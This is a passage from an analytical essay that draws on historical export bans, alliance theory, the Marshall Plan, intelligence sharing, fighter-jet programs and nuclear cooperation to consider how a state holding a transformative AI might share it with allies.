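Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines, though the Board of Trade could license exceptions. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, William Huskisson, who ran the board, told Parliament in 1826 that he allowed the export of bulky machines containing a lot of raw material and refused modern ones whose value lay in their ingenuity. In the same debate, Colonel Robert Torrens argued that Britain should keep its exclusive advantages "with a firm hand". Sir Henry Parnell replied that machines would make other countries richer and that Britain would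 eventually benefit from their wealth. They disagreed over what are now called relative and absolute gains.

By 1843 Britain's ban on exporting machinery was having little effect on foreign competitors. William Gladstone, by then president of the Board of Trade, told the House of Commons that foreign manufacturers had once paid 50% more than British ones for machinery because they depended on smugglers. They now paid 20% to 30% more for machines made abroad. If Britain lifted the ban, they would still pay for transport and import duties, so they would save only 5% to 10%. Machinery made up at most 5% of the cost of the finished goods, so the ban raised foreign manufacturers' costs by between a quarter and a half of one percent.

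Gladstone wanted to repeal the ban, so he had a reason to make its effect look small. But customs officers had been calling it unenforceable since 1824, and Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes from the Board of Trade's records that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. Exporters sent machines abroad in pieces. In the Hansard debate, another member of Parliament guessed that smugglers had taken out a million pounds' worth in the past year, twice the legal trade. Smugglers could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research.

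The ban also helped create foreign competitors. Belgium's machine exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was an exceptional year. Gladstone described an Italian buyer who had just sent his orders to Belgium because Britain could not promise delivery. Pascoe Grenfell had made a similar complaint in 1826 about the copper sheets that protected ships' hulls. When Britain stopped selling them to France, he said, the French built their own factories, and the one at Rouen became a formidable rival (Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*).

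Support for the ban on exporting machinery came mostly from people who used the machines. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book on manufacturing, that the law sacrificed the makers of machinery to its users. The cotton spinner James Dunlop was happy to let foreigners buy British yarn, which he sold, but not British machines. He admitted in evidence that they would eventually build their own, but said he would "keep them back for a while".

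Machine makers and their workers petitioned against the ban in 1826, when many were out of work and had foreign orders they could not legally fill. Manchester's Chamber of Commerce opposed free export, and the government sided with it. The main change by 1843 was that most cotton and wool manufacturers had stopped objecting. They had watched the government license exports of the machines they used, and many now favored free trade. Some flax manufacturers still resisted, and a few MPs wanted cheaper food for workers first, but the Commons backed repeal by 96 votes to 18.

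### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom never had a treaty, but its members, who eventually numbered 17, met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that none of them would sell to the bloc, including advanced computers and machine tools. In the same period the United States was transferring military technology directly to its allies, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Gowa and Mansfield would predict this combination of restricting trade with rivals and sharing technology with allies.

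Estimates of how far the Soviet Union lagged in electronics vary widely. The official who directed the Pentagon's export controls said in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet spying and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But a 1986 CIA report put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind, according to *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, an article from the American Foreign Service Association.

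We can't tell from these figures how much smaller the lead would have been without CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno think the embargo plausibly slowed the Soviet military but blame the Soviet economy for most of the gap. Factory managers had production quotas, which they could miss while learning to use a new technology. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, Western companies had moved on to newer technology. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the valve should be turned three times counterclockwise with both hands. Cappiello, in *Minding the Gap*, gives the controls more credit, arguing that they and the Soviet policies adopted in response widened the gap far more than anyone had expected.

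The Soviet government worked hard to get around CoCom's export controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were collecting foreign technology, some 60 of them at the consulate near Silicon Valley. Western companies also sold restricted technology. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers, which made the submarines harder to track. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviet Union the milling machines used to make the propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind when it learned that French companies were selling similar equipment.

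Exporters weakened the embargo for the same reason British machine makers had opposed theirs, but this time they could also point to foreign competitors who were already selling. CoCom's members could request exceptions, and they requested thousands a year when relations were friendlier in the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Only the United States restricted how foreign buyers could resell its goods, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

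American officials kept trying to add to the list of controlled goods. They reasoned that ordinary computers would prepare Soviet workers for more advanced ones, and in the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in shops. Presidents also tightened controls to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan and mistreating dissidents. European governments, which had agreed only to withhold military technology, resented this and argued bitterly with Washington, even though the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about 10% of their trade.

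Commercial pressure weakened CoCom, but it disbanded because the Cold War ended. As Eastern Europe became democratic, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that American companies wanted to sell there and that West European and Japanese companies were already doing so almost without restriction. CoCom closed in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### When a short delay is enough

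Britain and CoCom's members probably gained years rather than lasting monopolies. Whether that would be enough for a government with a transformative AI depends on how fast the technology is advancing. If two countries both start with an output of 2 in Davidson's equation, and a ban delays the start of one country's growth by four years, the other has only about 10% more output by year 10 but five times as much by year 49.

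The Soviet Union's greatest weakness was its inability to use the technology it obtained. A similar weakness might not protect an AI's owner, because a country that stole a capable model could ask it how to run a stolen factory. China is also far better than the Soviet Union was at absorbing foreign technology and far more important as a customer, so Lind and Mastanduno expect the current controls on China to be harder to sustain than CoCom's.

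Companies that would lose sales under a ban on AI exports would lobby against it, as British machine makers did, but they might have less time. The machine makers petitioned in 1826, and the ban on their exports was repealed seventeen years later. If one state could gain a decisive strategic advantage within a few years, its exporters could fail to get the ban repealed before then.

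## Why the leader of an alliance shares, and on what terms

An embargo works only if other suppliers join it, as the United States found when Toshiba sold milling machines to the Soviet Union. A government that wanted to keep a transformative AI from its rivals would need help from the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, and it might also want their bases, soldiers and votes. Political scientists disagree about why a leading state gives its allies anything in return. It may pay for things that benefit everyone because it gains the most from them. It may accept limits on its own power so that weaker states will follow it. Or it may trade protection and technology for obedience.

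### Paying for what everyone gets

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the depression of the 1930s was so severe because no country took charge of the world economy. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) explains his reasoning that economic stability is a public good, since all countries benefit whether or not they help maintain it. Small countries leave the work to others because their own efforts would make little difference. Only a very large country gains enough from stability to maintain it alone, so in Kindleberger's words "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

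Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied similar reasoning to NATO, using two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose each unit of defense costs 8, and Big Atlantis values the first four units at 24, 18, 12 and 6. Little Atlantis is half the size and values them at 12, 9, 6 and 3. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy three units and Little Atlantis two. Once they are allies, a force that protects one also protects the other. Big Atlantis still buys three, and Little Atlantis buys none, because a fourth is worth only 3 to it. The fourth unit would be worth 9 to them together, more than it costs, but neither will pay for it alone.

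The figures for 1964 fit this fairly well. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defense and Luxembourg 1.7%, and the larger NATO members generally spent larger shares. Portugal was poor and small but spent 7.7%, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and that fighting did nothing for its allies. Olson and Zeckhauser add that small allies bargain well because the leader can hardly threaten to abandon a country whose conquest would strengthen the common enemy.

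This explains less about AI than about armies, because the forces that defend Germany also protect Luxembourg, whereas the owner of an AI can serve one country and refuse the next. Kindleberger's argument therefore doesn't apply to access to the AI, but it does apply to some of its uses. The leader might use the AI to stop pandemics early or to find flaws in software used worldwide, and other countries would benefit even without access.

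Kindleberger and others also expected the world economy to become less stable as American dominance faded. The US share of OECD output fell from 58% in 1953 to about 40% in 1970 and then leveled off. Yet trade was still growing faster than output when Webb and Krasner reviewed the evidence in 1989. Either a 40% share was enough for the US to keep trade open, or other countries had come to value open trade enough to help maintain it.

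### Accepting limits in return for consent

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks what a state does with the sudden power it gains by winning a major war. It can dominate other states, withdraw, or try to build an order that they accept. A transformative AI could give a state similar power just as suddenly, without a war.

Weaker states fear that the leader will exploit or abandon them. If the leader ties itself to them through treaties and shared organizations, they have more reason to cooperate, and it does not have to coerce them in every dispute. The leader also gets rules that suit it and may outlast its lead. Ikenberry argues that a larger gap in power makes this bargain more attractive to both sides, because the leader can more easily give up short-term gains and weaker states have more to fear from an unrestrained leader. He thinks democracies make such commitments more convincingly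 than autocracies.

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises Ikenberry's book but doubts its claim that institutions such as NATO bind their members. The difficulty is that nobody can force the strongest member to obey.

A leader might still choose to follow agreed rules. Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025), in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, model a world in which the largest economy decides whether trade will follow such rules or bargaining power. A merely dominant leader would gain in the short run by bargaining from strength. But rules are hard to restore, so it may keep them if it expects to lose its lead and wants protection from the next leader. An overwhelmingly large leader keeps the rules because smaller countries would otherwise expect exploitation and refuse to take part.

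A transformative AI could remove both of the leader's reasons to share. A government that expected its lead to be permanent would not need protection from a successor, and one whose AI could produce everything it wanted would not care whether smaller countries took part.

### Selling protection for obedience

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Gilpin argues that a state powerful enough to change the international system will do so in its own interest, and will stop only when the drawbacks of further change would outweigh the benefits. Britain and later the United States provided security and open markets because it was profitable. Other countries often benefited too, but the leader set the rules and could make the others contribute.

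In such a bargain, an ally's share depends on its alternatives. Suppose American protection is worth 100 to an ally and costs the United States 20 to provide. Any price between 20 and 100 leaves both better off. If the ally can get equally good protection by spending 60 on its own forces, it will not pay more than 60. If American AI then makes those forces useless, the price can rise towards 100, although the ally is no safer. An ally that cannot offer at least 20 gets no protection.

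Leaders often defend such terms by claiming that the alternative is disorder. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, shows why allies should be wary of this claim. Both the benevolent and the coercive versions of hegemonic stability theory assume that the leader supplies public goods and that other states could not organize themselves to do so. Snidal dropped the second assumption in simple models and found that the group can be better off, and divide the gains more fairly, after the leader declines than when it was at its strongest.

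The three explanations lead to different expectations about what allies would receive:

| Why the leader shares | If it grows much stronger | If it no longer needs allies |
|---|---|---|
| It gains most from public goods | It provides more of them and pays a larger share | Allies still benefit from whatever it does for its own sake |
| It wants consent | It offers more rules and votes while its lead is new | It has no reason to accept new limits, and old ones slowly weaken |
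| It wants obedience | Allies pay more for the same protection | Allies with nothing to sell get nothing |

### The Marshall Plan

American policy after the Second World War helps to separate the effects of strength from those of need. In August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender, President Truman ended Lend-Lease, the program that had supplied America's allies during the war. Britain hoped for a gift but got a loan of $3.75 billion at 2% interest, on condition that it soon let foreigners convert the pounds they earned into dollars. Three years later the United States began giving Western Europe far more money, mostly as grants. The United States had by far the strongest economy throughout. The main changes were that Europe's recovery had stalled and Washington had become much more afraid of the Soviet Union.

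The Marshall Plan provided about $13 billion between 1948 and 1951, or around 5% of one year's American output. An equivalent program would have cost $88 billion in 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (1997).

Congress stated its motives for the Marshall Plan in the law itself. The passage reprinted in LibreTexts' *Findings and Declaration of Policy (The Marshall Plan)* says that conditions in Europe endangered lasting peace and the American national interest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* credits the aid with helping to weaken Europe's communist parties and increasing American trade with Europe.

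Marshall Plan aid came with many conditions. In his 1947 speech, Marshall warned that governments that tried to block other countries' recovery could expect no help (George C. Marshall Foundation, *The Marshall Plan*, 2014). The *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948* ruled out any assistance that would seriously impair the American economy and made continued aid depend on continued cooperation among the recipients. According to *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, Congress voted the money a year at a time, an American agency decided which goods to deliver, and recipient governments set aside matching funds in their own currencies. A minister told Parliament that Britain's agreement promised aid under the American law and "any subsequent amendment thereto" (Hansard, 1948), so Congress could change the terms on its own.

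Washington sometimes used aid to pressure its allies. When Dutch troops attacked the Indonesian republic in December 1948, it suspended the aid meant for the Dutch East Indies, and the threat of losing more helped persuade the Netherlands to accept Indonesia's independence. But Washington also tolerated policies it disliked. Britain was receiving more aid than any other country when its Parliament voted to nationalize the steel industry in 1949. Webb and Krasner note that the United States let Western Europe and Japan depart from free trade in order to keep them in its sphere of influence.

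European governments also had a say in dividing the grants. According to the Congressional Research Service, historians believe this bargaining helped create the habits of cooperation behind the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. This fits Ikenberry's idea that a leader gives weaker states a voice to win their consent. But Congress could have ended the program in any year, so the Europeans had very little power over the United States despite the generous benefits they received.

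The sequence from Lend-Lease to the 1945 loan to Britain to the Marshall Plan grants suggests that American generosity depended more on the need for allies than on American strength. The United States was generous when it feared losing its allies to a rival, and much less generous in the short period when it did not. A transformative AI could put its owner in a position like that of the United States in the autumn of 1945, with enormous power and little fear of losing allies.

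### Intelligence in circles

In 1946 the United States and Britain agreed to keep sharing the foreign communications they intercepted. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next ten years, and the group became known as the Five Eyes. Its members share most of this material with one another by default. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe wider, looser groups. Adding Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway makes nine countries, and adding Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden makes 14. Other countries deal with the United States individually. Partners outside the Five Eyes receive selected intelligence, and the United States may still spy on them.

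The United States limits who receives its intelligence reports because a recipient might leak them or reveal how it obtained them. The reports themselves, like model weights, are easy to copy. Contributions matter too. Britain brought skilled codebreakers and listening posts around the world, and Australia hosts an important satellite ground station at Pine Gap. But New Zealand is in the inner circle, while Germany and Japan, which could contribute far more, are not. Wartime trust and a common language seem to have decided who got in, and membership has lasted long after the war.

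In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American warship because the US government would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back military cooperation and withheld some intelligence, but New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes.

More recently, Washington has treated intelligence sharing as leverage. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push the Ukrainian government to negotiate with Russia. Lagassé (2025), in *Kicking Canada out of Five Eyes and NORAD?*, discusses a report that the US commerce secretary had told Canada's finance minister that Trump was considering expelling Canada from the Five Eyes. Lagassé found it hard to tell whether the threat was serious but thought Canada should prepare for it anyway.

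Partners can also withhold intelligence. Soon after the United States began attacking suspected drug boats in the Caribbean in September 2025, British officials reportedly stopped sharing information about such boats because they did not want to be complicit in the strikes. Only a partner with its own sources of intelligence can do this.

If the United States shared a transformative AI in the same way, a few countries might get nearly everything, a larger group would get restricted versions, and wealth alone would not get a country more access. The countries with the most access would also have to keep the AI as secure as its owner does, because a leak of the weights by one careless member would harm them all.

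### Two stealth fighters

Congress barred the export of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its time, in a 1997 spending law. Japan, a reliable ally, badly wanted the aircraft and could afford it. Foreign orders would have lowered the price and kept the factories open, but Congress kept the ban to protect the aircraft's secrets because the United States thought the technology gave it a decisive edge. Production ended after fewer than 200 aircraft.

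The United States took the opposite approach with the F-35. Eight partner countries helped pay for its development, with Britain contributing about $2 billion, and their orders made each aircraft cheaper. They could buy the aircraft and their companies could manufacture parts, but Washington kept the source code, which programmers would need to alter the software. Britain threatened to leave the program over this in 2006 and stayed after receiving assurances that it could operate the aircraft independently. In 2009 an American official said that no partner would get the code.

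An F-35 in a British hangar is harder to take away than access to an AI in an American data center. But it needs spare parts, software updates and files that help it recognize enemy radars, and its owner relies on an American-run system for most of these. Without them the aircraft can still fly, but it becomes less useful every year. An ally that had a copy of an AI's weights but couldn't train a successor would be in much the same position. Israel has been allowed more freedom than other F-35 buyers and has added its own electronic systems.

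Turkey was a partner in the F-35 program and made hundreds of the aircraft's parts. After it bought a Russian air-defense system, the United States expelled it from the program in 2019 and never delivered the aircraft it had ordered. The Pentagon had to spend several hundred million dollars finding new suppliers, and it continued to buy some Turkish parts for years. Turkey's role as a supplier made it somewhat harder to cut off quickly, but did not prevent its expulsion.

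When Trump announced the F-47, the planned successor to the F-22, in March 2025, he said that allies might get a version with about 10% less capability because "someday, maybe they're not our allies". Grieco made the same point about relative gains in 1988. Of the three explanations, the exchange of protection for obedience fits the fighters best, although the leader will not share some things whatever its allies offer in return.

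### What allies can withhold

For now, the United States could not build frontier AI without its partners. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of those chips. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers need, and another Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all of the insulating film used to package advanced processors. The Gulf states can offer energy, sites for data centers and money. In March 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The United States has since brought many of these countries into Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain.

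Each of these is a chokepoint only if the country that controls it can withstand the consequences of closing it. ASML's machines depend on light sources made in San Diego, so the United States could halt their production as easily as the Dutch government could halt their sale. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and perhaps for its survival. The Gulf states have the weakest position, because the United States could find other investors and build its own power stations, though that would take time.

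Japan used its own leverage in 2019, when it restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labor. South Korean companies kept their factories running with stocks and other suppliers, and their government paid for domestic production. South Korea also learned from the restrictions which dependencies to end first. Its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials, fell sharply and did not recover, but the most advanced light-sensitive chemicals were much harder to replace. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

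An ally that supplies the leader has leverage from the time the leader's stocks run out until the leader can replace the supply. Suppose that replacing ASML's machines would take six years of research and four years of construction. If a transformative AI made the research six times as fast and the construction twice as fast, the job would take three years instead of ten. A leader with a year's worth of spare machines and parts would then be vulnerable for two years. If it started work before the ally cut off supplies, it might not be vulnerable at all.

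Even during those two years, it could keep using the chips it already had. A halt in supply would slow the growth of its AI, which matters a lot in a close race but much less to a leader that is already far ahead.

The leader can also ask its allies to help it replace what they supply. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. The factories there still depend on Taiwanese engineers, but Taiwan's government could not easily shut the factories down, and each one gives the United States a little less reason to defend Taiwan. Taiwan has tried to limit this effect by keeping its most advanced production at home.

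The suppliers would have far more leverage if they acted together. A leader might replace Dutch machines in three years, but replacing Taiwanese chips and Japanese materials at the same time would be much harder. However, each supplier could get a better deal by negotiating separately, and the leader would have good reason to offer one.

### Allies who expect to be cut off

A leader that cuts off allies' access, or threatens to, can lose customers. Suppose an ally would spend 100 more to build its own version of an American service than to buy it, and would lose 400 if it were cut off without a replacement. Building becomes worthwhile when the chance of a cutoff is more than one in four. A leader that has always been reliable can keep the ally dependent. If a few threats raise the ally's estimate of that chance from 5% to 30%, the ally starts to build, and once it has paid for the replacement,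 later assurances will not bring back all of its business.

America's allies have been trying to depend on it less. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, has been looking for partners who could reduce the service's dependence on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a wider trend towards autonomy in intelligence. Canada's prime minister said in September 2026 that he was open to trade talks with Washington but would still diversify his country's ties, according to Rao's *US allies strengthen middle-power ties on fears of longterm isolationism* (2026).

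Threats can also get a leader what it wants. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise spending on defense and related needs to 5% of GDP by 2035, after Trump repeatedly questioned whether he would defend countries that spent too little. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was at least as important a reason. Still, Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out in 1966 that distrust among allies can make their combined forces larger, because each wants an army for its own purposes. But allies with their own armies have less need to do as the leader asks.

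Independence takes a long time, however. Japan, which could not buy the F-22, is developing a fighter with Britain and Italy and has insisted on the freedom to modify it. The partners do not expect the aircraft to enter service before 2035. Turkey first flew its own new fighter in 2024, but the engines were American. European leaders talked about autonomy, but the United States supplied almost two-thirds of the arms that European NATO members imported in 2020–2024, up from about half in the previous five years.

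An ally may be able to wait ten or fifteen years for a fighter, but that would be far too long if it were trying to match an AI that was improving every few months. A leader with a transformative AI might therefore worry less about driving allies away. A rival with its own AI to sell could still restrain the leader. If Washington treated an ally badly, that ally could turn to the rival, as Turkey turned to Russia for air defenses, and American officials would again have to consider what it would take to keep the ally.

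## How nuclear powers used and shared nuclear technology

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that suddenly puts one state far ahead of the rest. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had them. It had to decide what nuclear technology to share with the allies who had helped it build the bomb, and whether to use its lead against the Soviet Union before the lead disappeared.

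The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the explosive material. A country can enrich natural uranium until it is concentrated enough to explode, or run a reactor and extract the plutonium that forms in the fuel, a step called reprocessing. Civilian nuclear power can use the same processes. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller quotes an official 1946 American report, which found that bombs depended on "the same industry and same technology" as peaceful progress.

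### Britain and the Manhattan Project

British scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and their work encouraged the United States to begin a full-scale effort to build one. By early 1943 the Americans needed less help and were telling the British less. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, said the policy was to inform people who could use the information to fight the war. This policy excluded any information Britain wanted for use after the war.

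Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, and they signed an agreement in Quebec that August. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, committed both countries never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Scientists working on the same problems would share everything they knew, but information about large plants would be shared only as the project needed. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war.

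The agreement gave Britain a veto over the use of the American bomb, and no ally has had as much formal control since. Roosevelt granted the veto when he wanted help from British scientists and wanted the bomb built quickly. Britain consented to the bombing of Japan in July 1945, so we don't know whether the United States would have honored the veto if Britain had objected.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both countries chose to end it. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memo by Arneson, reports that in November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for "full and effective cooperation". But when Britain asked for help with reactors to make plutonium, Truman replied that the phrase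 covered only basic science. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

Congress then ended most of the exchange. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, banned sharing "restricted data", which included civilian information. Andrew Brown notes that offenders could face the death penalty. The UK Defence Journal reports that American officials found their copy of the 1944 agreement only years later, and that McMahon apologized to Churchill.

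The United States kept cooperating with Britain where it still gained from doing so. A participant interviewed in WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information* recalled that the two countries kept working together on intelligence and raw materials. The raw materials gave Britain some leverage. Under an arrangement made in July 1946, each country took half of the new uranium ore, much of it from the Belgian Congo. Britain had no plants that could use its half, so its stocks grew while the American program ran short.

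In late 1947 the United States reopened negotiations to get that ore. Under the deal of January 1948, it received most of the uranium, and Britain received information in nine agreed areas. The deal also ended the British veto by replacing the Quebec Agreement. Senators had been outraged to learn of the veto in 1947, and some wanted to withhold Marshall Plan aid until Britain gave it up. Britain gave up a chokepoint for little in return because it needed American money more than the United States needed uranium.

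By then Britain had decided to build its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had reportedly told colleagues in 1946 that Britain must have one with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". According to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*, Britain tested its first weapon in October 1952. The cutoff may have delayed the British bomb, but it also helped persuade the government that it could not rely on another country's weapons.

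### An offer to give up the bomb

While cutting off Britain, the Truman administration offered to place nuclear technology under international control. The American report of 1946 proposed an international agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

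The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls later, the reverse of the American plan. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own program while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviets expected America's friends to outvote them in the agency. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the Soviet proposal would have had the Americans disarm without knowing whether he was. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

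Historians disagree about whether Washington expected the plan to succeed. The United States would have given up a great deal but kept its knowledge, so if the agency had collapsed, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists might not have.

### Four years of monopoly

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any other state that tried. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

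The case for a preventive war depends on the chance of a worse war later. Suppose that war now would do 100 units of harm and that a later war against a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would do 1,000. If attacking now were certain to prevent the later war, it would be worthwhile when the chance of that war was above 10%. If the attack had only an even chance of preventing it, that chance would have to be above 20%.

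In the late 1940s, an American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union might well have failed. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and large teams needed days to assemble one. In 1949, a military committee reported that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender. The Soviet army could still have occupied Western Europe, because the United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

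Officials also thought they had more time than they did. American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

The United States won few concessions from its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Truman sent bombers to Britain of the type that had attacked Hiroshima, but these could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended the blockade the next year, after an airlift had shown that the city could survive it.

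American restraint in these years is weak evidence that a state would not exploit a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States never had one. The mid-1950s are a better test. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many, with few ways of delivering them to America. President Eisenhower wondered privately that year whether the United States had a duty to start a war before its position got worse. In 1954 his administration formally ruled out preventive war. But by then a Soviet attack could have destroyed European cities, so even in this case the United States could not have attacked safely.

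Governments have been more willing to attack countries that could not retaliate in kind. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programs and notes that many of the targets were under international inspection. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025.

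### Reactors for peaceful use

In December 1953 Eisenhower told the United Nations that nuclear technology should be used for medicine, farming and electricity around the world. This policy, called Atoms for Peace, reversed much of the secrecy the United States had imposed in 1946. The Soviet Union and Britain now had bombs and would soon have reactors to export, so keeping everything secret would have reduced American influence without preserving the American monopoly.

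The United States shared civilian nuclear technology to improve relations with other countries. From 1957 to 1979 it provided Iran with a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and shielded rooms in which scientists could separate plutonium. According to Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Washington wanted to strengthen its alliance with Iran and influence the price of oil. The alliance ended after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept the equipment. Between 1988 and 1992 it secretly practiced extracting plutonium from material it had irradiated in the American reactor.

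India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied to make the device it tested in 1974. The US Congress responded in 1978 with stricter conditions for nuclear exports. The United States stopped fueling an Indian power station that it had helped build, but France took over the supply in 1982.

NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* reports that the United States has agreements with 22 countries, Taiwan, and two international bodies. The agreements allow nuclear trade but do not authorize particular shipments, so the US government keeps control of each transfer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, some members of Congress want all future partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009.

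India has done better than the UAE. It never promised to give up nuclear weapons, but in 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to resume selling it reactor parts and fuel. Fuhrmann argues in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* that Washington wanted India's help in balancing China's power.

### Britain's return

American weapon designers began sharing their work with Britain again in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite the year before, which suggested that its missiles would soon be able to reach American cities, and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress changed the law to permit exchanges with allies that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons by themselves, a condition only Britain met. The two air forces had maintained close ties while the designers were not sharing their work, and *Military nuclear relations between the United States and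 Great Britain* (Ball, 2009) considers those ties essential to understanding the politics of the period.

The United States gave Britain more help after Britain had built its own bomb, because Britain then had designs and test results to trade, and because withholding information could no longer keep it from becoming a nuclear power. France tested its first weapon in 1960, and it also received help later. From the early 1970s, American officials secretly told French scientists whether their ideas were on the right track.

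Britain later bought American missiles for its submarines. It makes the warheads itself, and its prime minister can order their use without American permission. But the missiles come from a stock that the two countries share in the state of Georgia, so Britain would struggle to keep its force running in the long term if the United States withdrew. The two countries do share real power, but Britain has much less independence than Bevin wanted.

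### Soviet help to China

The Soviet Union went further than the United States by helping an ally that had no bomb. In 1957 it promised China a sample weapon, and from 1958 it supplied key parts for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) attributes this help partly to Soviet fears of an American attack on China after a crisis over Taiwan. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also wanted Mao Zedong's political support in 1957.

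In June 1959 Khrushchev refused to send the sample bomb, and he recalled his experts the following year. He was trying to improve relations with the United States and thought Mao was reckless about the risk of war. Chinese scientists code-named their own bomb 596, after the year and month of the refusal. They completed the enrichment plant that the Soviets had left unfinished and tested a weapon in October 1964.

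Five years later, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and the Soviet government considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites. It had delayed China's nuclear program by withdrawing its help, but it could not take back the equipment and training it had already provided.

### Bombs on allied bases

The United States began moving nuclear weapons to Europe in 1954, and by the early 1970s it had more than 7,000 there. Allied crews trained to use some of them in a war. In 1960, congressmen visiting bases in Europe found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs, ready to take off and guarded by very few Americans. The Kennedy administration fitted the weapons with electronic locks so that nobody could set them off without a code from the United States.

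The United States also considered a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. It hoped this would satisfy West Germany, which might otherwise want its own bomb. But the United States insisted on a veto over any launch, so allies would have paid for ships they could not use alone. Most allies had little enthusiasm for the plan, and President Johnson let the idea lapse. From the late 1960s, allies could discuss nuclear plans in a NATO committee.

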